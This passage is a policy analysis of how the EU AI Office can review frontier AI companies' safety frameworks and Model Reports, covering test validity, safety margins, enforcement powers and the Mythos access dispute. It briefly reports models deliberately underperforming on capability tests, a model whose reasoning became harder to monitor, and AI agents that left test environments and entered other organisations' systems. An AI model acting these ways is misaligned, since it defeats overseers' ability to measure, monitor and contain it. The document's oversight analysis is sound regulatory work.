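A report can include a required item but give the reviewer very little information. GovAI's proposed rubric for model specifications gives the example of a rule against helping to build chemical or nuclear weapons that does not specify whether the model may give general facts about them. GovAI also argues that a company must supply the system prompt for each of its own products that uses the model, since a chatbot and a programming interface may give the same model different instructions. Reviewers can compare the supplied prompts with those that outsiders have extracted from the products.

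An omitted test result is harder to notice, and the best clue may be the company's Framework. If the company committed there to testing whether the model can copy itself to another computer, and the Model Report contains no such test, the reviewer knows to ask for it.

Reviewers can compare the two documents without access to the model, but they may need old versions of the Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies. It found that xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded in cyber tests. The final policy, released that August, omitted those thresholds. Anyone who compared Grok 4 only with the final policy would not have known that it had exceeded the earlier thresholds. The list of changes that comes with each updated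 Framework should help the Office's reviewers spot such revisions.

Safeguards also need to correspond to the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that the safeguards in xAI's policy, such as safety training and filters, did not correspond to its thresholds.

Consistency with a vague Framework is easy to achieve. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including a pause in development. These phrases don't commit a company to act, so perfect consistency with such a Framework shows little.

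### Risk scenarios

The Code requires scenarios for each risk the company identifies, and the company must include the four risks the Code names. Among the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded, only Meta's and xAI's contained concrete scenarios or chains of events. Meta described a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date software and multi-factor authentication. xAI listed five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. With this much detail, a reviewer can check whether the company tested the model's ability to help at each step.

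The scenarios also have to cover every part of a risk. For cyberattacks, Samwald and colleagues list finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, using that code in real operations and attacking many targets at once. A company that tested only the first of these would leave most of the risk unexamined, however long its chapter on cyberattacks was.

Reading one company's report is a poor way to find a danger that the company has overlooked, but the Office also receives reports from competing companies. If two companies describe a route to harm that a third does not mention, the Office can ask the third about it without revealing where the idea came from.

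### Whether the tests could have found the ability

The Code requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the conditions of the test, for example because the company ran enough trials and kept the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model would behave in the real world. Reproducibility means other people can get the same result with the same materials.

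A model may get a low score because it lacks the ability being tested, but it may also have refused the task, run into a software bug, received poor instructions or deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). A good Model Report gives evidence against each of these other explanations. It should also show that the test can be passed, for instance by reporting that a human expert passed it with the same tools.

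Reviewers can see whether this evidence is missing, but they usually have to take the company's word that its engineers looked hard for bugs. Some companies have said very little publicly about the subject. Five of the 12 policies scored zero for showing that the company's testing methods matched what a real attacker could achieve, while OpenAI's scored 90%.

### Safety margins and safeguards

According to Samwald and colleagues, a safety margin has to allow for at least three possibilities: the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and attackers may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company's tier starts at a 50% success rate and its model scores 35%. If new tools raised the previous model's score by 20 points in the six months after release, the 15-point margin is too small.

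The Office can check this kind of reasoning against the company's earlier reports and updates, which will become more useful as they accumulate. But the Code also allows companies to estimate risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and the margin between two words is hard to check. None of the policies that Stelling and colleagues graded expressed the acceptable level of risk as a combination of probability and severity.

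The most useful evidence about safeguards is a comparison of the model with and without them. The Code requires this comparison, as well as tests in which people try to defeat the safeguards. A strong report would state who the testers were, how long they spent, how often they succeeded and what the company fixed afterwards. Companies have been reluctant to commit to figures in public. None of the 12 policies scored above 10% for setting measurable targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules).

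A reviewer should also check whether the company tested the version it released. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had not updated the system card for Llama 4 Maverick to reflect changes in its safeguards. If a Model Report were similarly out of date, its test results could be genuine but describe a version no longer in use.

### Independent assessment

An evaluator described as "external" in a Model Report may not have been independent. A reviewer needs to know who paid the evaluator, which version of the model it received, how long it had for testing and who controlled publication of the results.

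The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes several arrangements for publishing external evaluators' findings. Some evaluators could publish without approval if they tested the model after its release, while others first had to let the company review and possibly redact their work. One company wrote its own summary of the findings and let the evaluator check the facts. OpenAI published excerpts and had the final say over what went into its system card.

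A company's summary of an evaluator's report can be accurate and still leave out the evaluator's main doubt, so reviewers should read the report itself if the company was able to attach it. The Code also lets a company have the evaluator tell the Office directly what access and resources it received. Reviewers should prefer this to the company's own account, because the evaluator is more likely to mention that it had too little time.

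### Worked example: a model that failed a hacking test

Suppose a company has adopted the cyberattack tier in METR's example Framework, which a model reaches if it succeeds at 50% of challenges that would take a human expert eight hours. The company gives its new model one attempt at each of 20 such challenges, and the model fails them all. The company concludes in its Model Report that the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack, and releases it without special safeguards against hacking.

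A model with a true success rate of 50% would fail 20 times in a row only about once in a million, so if the company ran the test properly, its model is almost certainly below the tier. But the company concludes more than this, and the reviewer should ask about four things.

| Subject | Questions for the company | An answer that would undermine the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | How long did you spend improving the instructions and the software around the model? Did you train it further for hacking? Did you use a version that does not refuse? | Two engineers spent three days on it and used the public version, which refused seven of the 20 challenges |
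| Tools | Could the model run code, use standard hacking software and search the internet? How long could it work? Did any runs crash? | Each run stopped after 30 minutes, although customers can leave the model working overnight |
| Number of attempts | How many attempts did it get at each challenge? How close did it come? Could it learn from its mistakes? | It had one attempt at each, and several runs failed only at the last step |
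| Comparison with people | Who measured the eight hours? How many experts took part, and did they have the same tools? | The company estimated the time, and no expert tried the challenges |

The Code requires companies to match the skill of the attackers in their risk scenarios. It does not define a typical hacking group for this purpose, but for protecting models against theft it defines one as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Three days of work by two engineers falls far short of that effort.

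The number of attempts matters because an attacker can often try again. The table below shows that a short run of failures is only weak evidence of a low success rate. Its second column gives the highest plausible success rate, meaning the rate at which that many failures in a row would happen one time in 20. The third gives the chance that an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once if the model had that success rate.

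| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |

For *n* failed attempts, the highest plausible success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This assumes that all attempts are equally hard and that one failure does not make the next more likely, which is only roughly true of real challenges. Even so, a model that fails 20 out of 20 attempts can be well below a 50% tier and could still help a criminal willing to keep trying. The reviewer should therefore question whether the tier is set at the right level, as well as whether the test is sound.

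The comparison with people is easy to neglect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that developers sometimes say a model is above the human average without saying which people they compared it with, or give no human comparison at all. In the hacking example, if the challenges would actually take an expert 20 hours, the model's failure is weak evidence about whether it can do eight-hour tasks.

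The company's conclusion also goes beyond what it tested. The test measured whether the model could complete a challenge alone, but the Code's definition of the risk includes making attacks much easier for people. A model that fails every challenge might still find the vulnerability that a human hacker needs. To rule this out, the company would need a study comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

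The five sample runs in the Model Report can help reveal problems such as refusals and bugs. If the model refused seven of the 20 challenges, five randomly chosen runs have a 92% chance of including at least one refusal. If a bug spoiled only two runs, the chance of seeing at least one of them is 45%. Since there are only 20 runs, the Office should ask for all of them.

A reviewer could use these documents alone to reject the claim that the model cannot help with a serious cyberattack. Good answers to all four sets of questions would support the narrower claim that the model is below the company's tier, but someone would have to rerun some of the challenges to confirm even that.

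### How published frameworks and system cards have scored

Model Reports are confidential, so researchers have graded the documents that companies publish. In the most detailed of these studies, Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the 12 policies from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers made the first assessment, and two others checked it for consistency.

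| Area | Median score | Highest score | Score for combining the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The scores are low partly because the researchers held a young industry to the standards of industries with decades of practice. The last column is more useful to a regulator because it shows that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score three times the median, so closing much of the gap would not require new science.

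The study graded whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that was far too high. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an AI company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had graded.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used a wider range of evidence, including system cards, research papers, test results and a company survey. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic ranked first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

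Two of the six areas, risk assessment and safety frameworks, are close to what the Office reviews. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, no company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, and four got an F. For safety frameworks, the best grade was a B- and two companies failed. The institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

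Neither study measured compliance with the Code, although Stelling and colleagues noted that their criteria resemble parts of it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* directly matched passages from the frameworks and model cards of over a dozen companies with the measures in the Code's third draft. It gave no scores and did not assess legal compliance.

Rankings also depend on the criteria. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21%, slightly above Google DeepMind's 20%. AI Lab Watch, which graded more than written commitments, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. If the AI Office scored Model Reports, its rankings would also depend on the criteria it chose, and it could end up rewarding companies for thorough paperwork.

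### What public documents reveal about the confidential ones

A company with a poor public framework may have given the Office a better one. In July 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Mistral publish a full safety framework. But Mistral has signed the Code, so if it has a systemic-risk model, it must have given the Office a Framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether that Framework is excellent or barely adequate.

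A published framework may not be the document the Office holds. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its existing safety policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the existing policy because it was more comprehensive.

Public documents are more useful for finding contradictions. If a system card describes one attempt per challenge and the Model Report describes ten, the reviewer should ask why. Outside tests can also raise questions. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a public dashboard that shows test results on the Code's four named risks and where data is missing. If a model scored much higher on such a dashboard than on the same test in its Model Report, the company's testing would probably be at fault. A lower score would be weaker evidence of a fault, because outsiders may have tested a version that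 refuses dangerous requests.

Public evidence can therefore give the Office reasons to look more closely at a Model Report, but it cannot replace reading the report. It is even less useful to outsiders trying to judge the Office, because they cannot see the evidence reviewers had or the questions they asked.

### The objection that companies set their own exam

All seven checks rely to some extent on the company's choices, such as how it defines its risk tiers, what it counts as a conclusive test and when it stops testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that many of these choices are value judgements that companies present as technical decisions, and that more access to models will not solve the problem.

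One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done it. This is cautious, and it can change the result a lot. In the hacking example, the model solved none of the 20 challenges but refused seven, so OpenAI's method would raise its score from zero to 35%.

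Her other two examples are less technical. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and relied mainly on its good behaviour. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later its chief executive committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Martino Lena accepts that all these decisions may be defensible but does not think safety should depend on companies' good faith.

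The Code's definitions support part of her argument. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept as best. The Code often requires the "state of the art", which must go beyond best practice, but companies still have much influence over that baseline. Competition can also lower standards. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did.

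Martino Lena acknowledges that the Code makes companies justify some of these choices, such as their risk tiers, but objects that companies still decide how much justification to give and what counts as adequate, and that many other choices go unrecorded. The Code helps somewhat with those by letting the Office ask signatories about their key decisions and why they chose particular methods. As CSET pointed out, setting the criteria in advance also makes them harder to change just before a release.

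Martino Lena proposes that the next version of the Code include a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points at which companies make these judgements. It could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Companies would record each decision in the taxonomy and the principles behind it. The Office could then see which companies were outliers and challenge them, without prescribing the answer.

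This would make reports easier to compare. If every company had to state how it counted refusals, how many attempts it allowed and why it stopped testing, a reviewer could put the answers side by side in an afternoon. But the proposal has several weaknesses:

- **Disclosure does not make a choice safe.** A company could record a reckless threshold in the right box, and the Office would still need the expertise to challenge it.
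- **The boundary is unclear.** The number of attempts in a hacking test is a statistical question and also a judgement about how much risk to accept. Companies and the Office could spend a long time arguing over what belongs in the taxonomy.
- **It adds work.** A list of dozens of decisions for every model would give a small unit more to read, and companies would soon learn to fill it with standard phrases.
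- **It would take time and have gaps.** The Code would have to change first, and companies that have not signed it could ignore the taxonomy.

A short version would avoid some of these problems. The Office could start with a standard form covering about ten choices that often change a result, such as how to treat refusals.

### The Commission's own interpretation

The Commission can also reduce companies' discretion by explaining what the Code requires. On 28 October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it found most in need of clarification. This measure requires companies to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that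 it is adequate.

The study interprets the wording, context and purpose of the measure, and notes how it reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then uses this analysis to set priorities for companies and draw up a detailed checklist, which a reviewer can apply without access to the model. For example, the Code presumes that a company has met Measure 8.1 if it satisfies several conditions. One is that a senior executive who monitors systemic risk is not also in charge of research or product development. An organisation chart and a job description would provide much of the evidence needed to check this.

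The checklist may also fill a gap, since eight of the 12 policies in the SaferAI study scored zero for having an executive risk officer. But it does not address Martino Lena's main objection, because a company can assign every responsibility correctly and still give its model only one attempt at each hacking challenge.

The choices she is most concerned about fall under the Code's rules on risk tiers, safety margins and testing. Guidance on these choices would be harder to write, because aviation and nuclear power offer no precedent for how many attempts an AI model should get or how to count its refusals. It would also be more useful to reviewers, who could cite a published expectation instead of arguing each case from scratch.

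## Requesting more information and testing the model

By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have used only one of its new enforcement powers, the power to demand information, which takes the least staff time. Testing a leading model requires computers, secure facilities, unpublished tests and specialists. The Office probably can't yet test for all four main risks without outside help.

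The table lists the available steps from mildest to most severe.

| Step | When it is possible | What the provider can do | Staff time (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before a request for information, access or measures; always optional | Explain its work, offer commitments | A few days for two or three specialists |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When the Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Ask for more time | About 80 hours per provider |
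| Model evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Object to an outside expert | About 1,100 hours per model |
| Required measures (Article 93) | When "necessary and appropriate" | Offer binding commitments instead | Mainly lawyers, plus specialists to check the changes |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | See the evidence, reply, go to court | Possibly several thousand hours |

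The 80 hours come from the middle case of the workload estimate. The 1,100 hours assume two specialists for each of the four main risks, working for six weeks at 23 productive hours a week. That is nearly as much work as reviewing three Model Reports.

The Commission can skip steps. For example, it can test a systemic-risk model without first demanding documents, or fine a company for a false answer without testing its model.

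The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. The public could comment on a draft from 12 March to 9 April, according to the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The final rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

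### Dialogue, and the year when it was the only tool

In a structured dialogue, the Office can ask about a company's internal tests and safeguards before it demands access to a model. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour.

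The European Commission says that in the year before the Office's enforcement powers began, the Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office still prefers to use these talks first and has said they may intensify, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found supervision that year "very cooperative". Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (July 2026) described Brussels as relying on negotiated access to American models.

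Little is public about how companies submitted the documents, who read them or whether the Office sent written comments. Signatories had promised to send Frameworks and Model Reports, so the Office should have had a good number of them by the summer. Commissioner Virkkunen later said that some providers did not need a formal request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. This suggests that the Office had learned a lot from those companies, or at least that it was satisfied with continuing the dialogue.

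Informal talks are useful because a company's engineers may admit a weakness that its lawyers would remove from a written reply. But outsiders cannot tell whether the Office asked hard questions in these talks. The best evidence may come from later cases, if they show whether the Office had already asked about the weakness that caused the problem.

### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The law sets no standard deadline, and a company can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

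Requests work best when they are precise. In the earlier example of a model that failed 20 hacking challenges, a request to "describe your cyber testing" would probably produce a longer version of the Model Report. The Office would learn more by asking for the logs of all 20 runs and a list of every other hacking test the company ran on that model. A company that had left out an awkward result would then have to disclose it or risk a fine for giving a misleading answer.

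A lawyer can draft most of a request for more information, but a specialist has to identify what is missing from the provider's documentation. Reading the reply may take much longer than writing the request, especially if the reply contains thousands of pages of logs.

### The first formal requests

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Forkast's date of 29 August must be wrong, because two news outlets reported the requests on 26 August. In one of those reports, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

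In MLex, Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and how they train their models. Euractiv reported that more than 30 had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that some developers of the most advanced models also got questions about security. The Euractiv report fits Mätzler's account of extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Most likely, all the companies got questions about the general duties and a much smaller group also got the safety questions.

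Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Because Virkkunen exempted some companies already in close dialogue, a leading developer may have received no request in this round.

She described the safety questions in general terms. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI;
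- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Signatories already have to cover most of these subjects in their Frameworks and Model Reports, so the Office can check their answers against documents it already has. As Virkkunen described them, none of the questions concerns the results of tests for dangerous abilities, which are the hardest part of a report to judge. The written requests may have been more demanding than her summary suggests.

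Mätzler did not find the requests simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information". He thought the Office "has done its homework" and inferred that it expected companies to have used the first year to work out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, write their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or comply in another way.

Mätzler's opinion deserves some weight because he saw the process from the companies' side, but his firm benefits if providers take the Office seriously. A good questionnaire shows that the people who wrote it understand the AI Act, but not that they can tell a sound answer about model security from a merely plausible one.

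According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets a second one before it risks a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, so sending one seems to be the Commission's choice. Each round delays the answer, and some companies replace their models every few months. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that in early September, after the requests had gone out, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step necessary to make companies comply.

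### When the Office can test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can test a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance. It can also test a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. The Office must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission's request for access must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline.

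The AI Act mentions access through a programming interface and to source code, but the implementing rules go much further. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can demand the same access that the company's own employees have. The company must also remove any technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

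Customers usually get a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and a tester who uses it may learn only that the refusals work. In the hacking example, the model refused seven of the 20 challenges. With the same access as employees, the Office could retry those seven on a version without refusals, if the company had one.

The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity. Suppose the Office reran the 20 challenges with 15 attempts each and eight hours per attempt, for a total of 2,400 hours of running time. The testing would take 20 days on an account that allowed five sessions at once, but one day on an account that allowed 100.

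The Commission may require a company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the company could train its next model on the test questions, which would make later scores meaningless. The Office would then need to keep careful records of its own, since the company could dispute the results and would have no logs to check them against.

The Commission can appoint outside experts through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but these do not automatically disqualify the expert. An automatic ban would be hard to apply because many of the best evaluators work for the companies. A provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection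 clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation. The article does not require an announcement, so an evaluation could be under way. But the member states' representatives on the AI Board would know about it, so it would be difficult to keep secret for long.

### Whether the Office could test a frontier model itself

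**Computing power** is the smallest obstacle as long as the provider runs the model, because the Office then needs little more than ordinary computers and the right kind of account. The Office would need far more to run a model itself. A model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A single copy would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running many sessions at once would take more. The EU's publicly supported AI Factories have powerful machines, but researchers and companies share them, so they may not be suitable for another company's secret weights.

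The Office would find it hard to handle a leading model's weights securely. They are worth stealing, and a copy in Brussels would give thieves another target. The implementing rules require outside experts to have security protocols, but little is public about the Office's own facilities. Testing the model on the provider's computers with logging switched off would usually be safer. The Office would then have to verify that the provider had supplied the model customers use, apart from any safeguards it had agreed to remove.

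Test suites have to be at least partly secret, because published questions may be in a model's training data. Contractors are supposed to develop some of these tests for the Office, but it is unclear how many are ready. The tests will also need to be replaced regularly, because a test that every new model passes no longer helps identify which models are more dangerous.

The AI Office's tightest limit is its number of specialists. Under the estimate, one evaluation would occupy eight people, about a fifth of the AI Safety unit, for six weeks, while new Model Reports kept arriving. The unit seems strongest in cybersecurity.

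On this evidence, the Office could probably run a credible hacking test through a provider's interface within a few weeks. Tests on weapons or manipulation would depend much more on contractors and panel members. Examining a model's internals for signs that it deliberately underperforms would be hardest, because the methods are immature and few people anywhere can apply them.

An evaluation could fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the Office tested only the public version of a model, gave it one attempt per task and found nothing, its report might look reassuring. The seven checks for a company's Model Report would be just as useful for checking the Office's own results.

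### Ordering changes or stopping a release

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measures from providers. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

| Measure | Condition in the text |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Article 53 (documentation and copyright) or Article 54 (representatives of non-EU providers) | "Necessary and appropriate" |
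| Steps to reduce a systemic risk | An Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |

The list does not include an order to comply with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission normally has to evaluate a model before it can order a safety fix. If the Office lacks the capacity to test a model, the Commission therefore loses one of its most useful legal options as well as a source of evidence.

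The Commission could still accept binding commitments, fine the company for breaching Article 55, or restrict the model. The text does not require an evaluation first, but judges would probably expect strong technical evidence before upholding a restriction. The Office could therefore have to choose between asking for voluntary cooperation and trying to take the model off the market.

The implementing rules also let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The measures can include preventing a company from making a model available.

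Interim measures are the closest thing the Commission has to a medicines regulator's power to withhold approval. They are useful only if someone at the Office spots the danger within days, perhaps from an interim report without full test results. A company might also go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order them, since Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures.

Lawyers would draft an order, but technical staff would have to specify what the company must change and later check whether the changes worked. That could mean repeating many of the original tests.

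### Fines and the company's defence

*Article 101* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The ceiling is the same whether a provider breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or answers it falsely, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a required measure.

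Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer requests and for refusing access, but Article 101 contains no lower tier. The difference is large, since Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. With a lower tier, a company that had seriously broken the rules might have found it cheaper to hide the evidence and pay the smaller fine.

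Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, but annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A company could therefore attach a great deal of technical material that reviewers would have to read.

The company can see every document that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. It can also name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts who may see almost the whole file unredacted, though they may not share it with the company. If the Office relies on its own tests, some of those experts will check them for the same flaws that the Office's reviewers look for in a Model Report, such as bugs, unrealistic tasks and too few attempts.

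When the Commission sets a fine, it has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the misconduct if it continued over time. Each investigative step, including an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A staff shortage is therefore unlikely to make a case expire, but a fine imposed several years later would concern a model the company had long since replaced.

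### Putting EU safety teams inside developers

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI developers. The Office usually learns about a model's test results at release, while an embedded team could see problems during development and ask an engineer about them the same day. The team might also notice if a company had stopped a test early or left a bad result out of its report.

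Current law probably does not allow permanent teams. Article 92 grants access only to evaluate a particular model, and the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research. During an evaluation, the Commission could demand the same access as employees, but only until the evaluation ended. A company could still invite a team, much as Anthropic has promised to do with outside evaluators.

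Staffing is a bigger problem. Stationing two inspectors at each of ten providers would take up half of the AI Safety unit, and many of them would have to move to the United States or China. Stationing four at each of the three leading companies would still leave 12 fewer reviewers in Brussels. Inspectors who spend years inside one company may also come to share its assumptions or hope for a job there. The Office could limit this risk by rotating them, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

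A more modest version of Hungary's idea seems worth trying. With the company's consent, the Office could send a small team for a few weeks before the release of an especially capable model, and give the team a written list of questions to answer.

### Complaints and whistleblowers

The Office can also get evidence from people outside a company's management. In August 2026 it opened three confidential reporting channels, according to the European Commission.

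| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation | Breaches by providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | Breaches by the provider of that model |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of AI systems or models | Possible breaches of the AI Act |

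*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that the Complaint Tool is based on Article 85 of the AI Act and that downstream companies can complain about technical documentation, copyright policy and cybersecurity, among other things. If a downstream company's complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the proceedings without a fine.

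An independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot such as ChatGPT can use the Complaint Tool, because the Office supervises that product. None of the three channels is clearly open to a researcher who finds the same flaw in a model that its developer offers only to other companies, although the researcher could still email the Office or a member of the scientific panel.

Downstream companies will be most useful for identifying practical problems. They may notice that a model doesn't behave as its documentation describes, or that an update has weakened its safeguards. But they depend on the provider for their own products, so some will hesitate to complain.

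Whistleblowers can reveal information that the AI Office could not find by reading a provider's Model Report, however carefully. For example, an employee may know that the company ran a second set of hacking tests and left the results out of the report. The Office can check this claim by requesting those results. One good tip could save weeks of testing, but someone with enough technical knowledge to recognise a serious report has to separate the few valuable ones from complaints about bad answers and billing.

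Only five people may have known about the missing tests, so the company could infer from a precise request that one of them had talked. The Office may therefore have to ask for a much wider set of results to hide its source. If the case led to proceedings, the company's outside lawyers might also see documents that the whistleblower had supplied. The lawyers could not pass these documents on, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document whose disclosure would do too much harm. These safeguards may not reassure an engineer in California who is considering contacting the Office, especially since EU law offers limited protection against an American employer.

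## The first hard cases: Mythos and the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but the two hardest cases of the year began before then. In the spring, European politicians demanded access to Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In July, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

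### The dispute over access to Mythos

In May 2026, The Parliament Magazine reported that Anthropic had denied the EU access to Mythos. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP. Both companies were free to decide because the Commission could not yet demand access to any model.

It is unclear what the Office had received about Mythos by then. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic had to send the Office a Framework, and also a Model Report by the day it placed Mythos on the EU market. Offering the model to a few selected European customers would probably count as placing it on the market. If Anthropic offered it to nobody in the EU, it may not have had to send a Model Report. So the Office might have had a detailed safety case for Mythos, or only a general document on how Anthropic manages risk.

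People also wanted access for two reasons. Reviewers need a model to check the company's claims about it, while banks and cybersecurity agencies want to use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access for reviewers, but it does not help a bank that wants to check its own software.

The European Parliament's internal market committee debated Mythos on 6 May, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Anthropic refused to take part. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to develop models to protect itself. José Cepeda, from the same group, warned that the AI Act does not cover military systems. Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that the rules could deal with open-source models that developers in China or elsewhere might produce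 within six to twelve months.

Despina Spanou, a deputy head of the Commission's digital department, answered that the EU's cybersecurity rules were "designed to be future-proof" and now needed proper implementation. She acknowledged that talks on revising the Cybersecurity Act could reveal gaps. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, pointed to the powers the Commission would have from 2 August, including the power to restrict a model on the European market in extreme cases.

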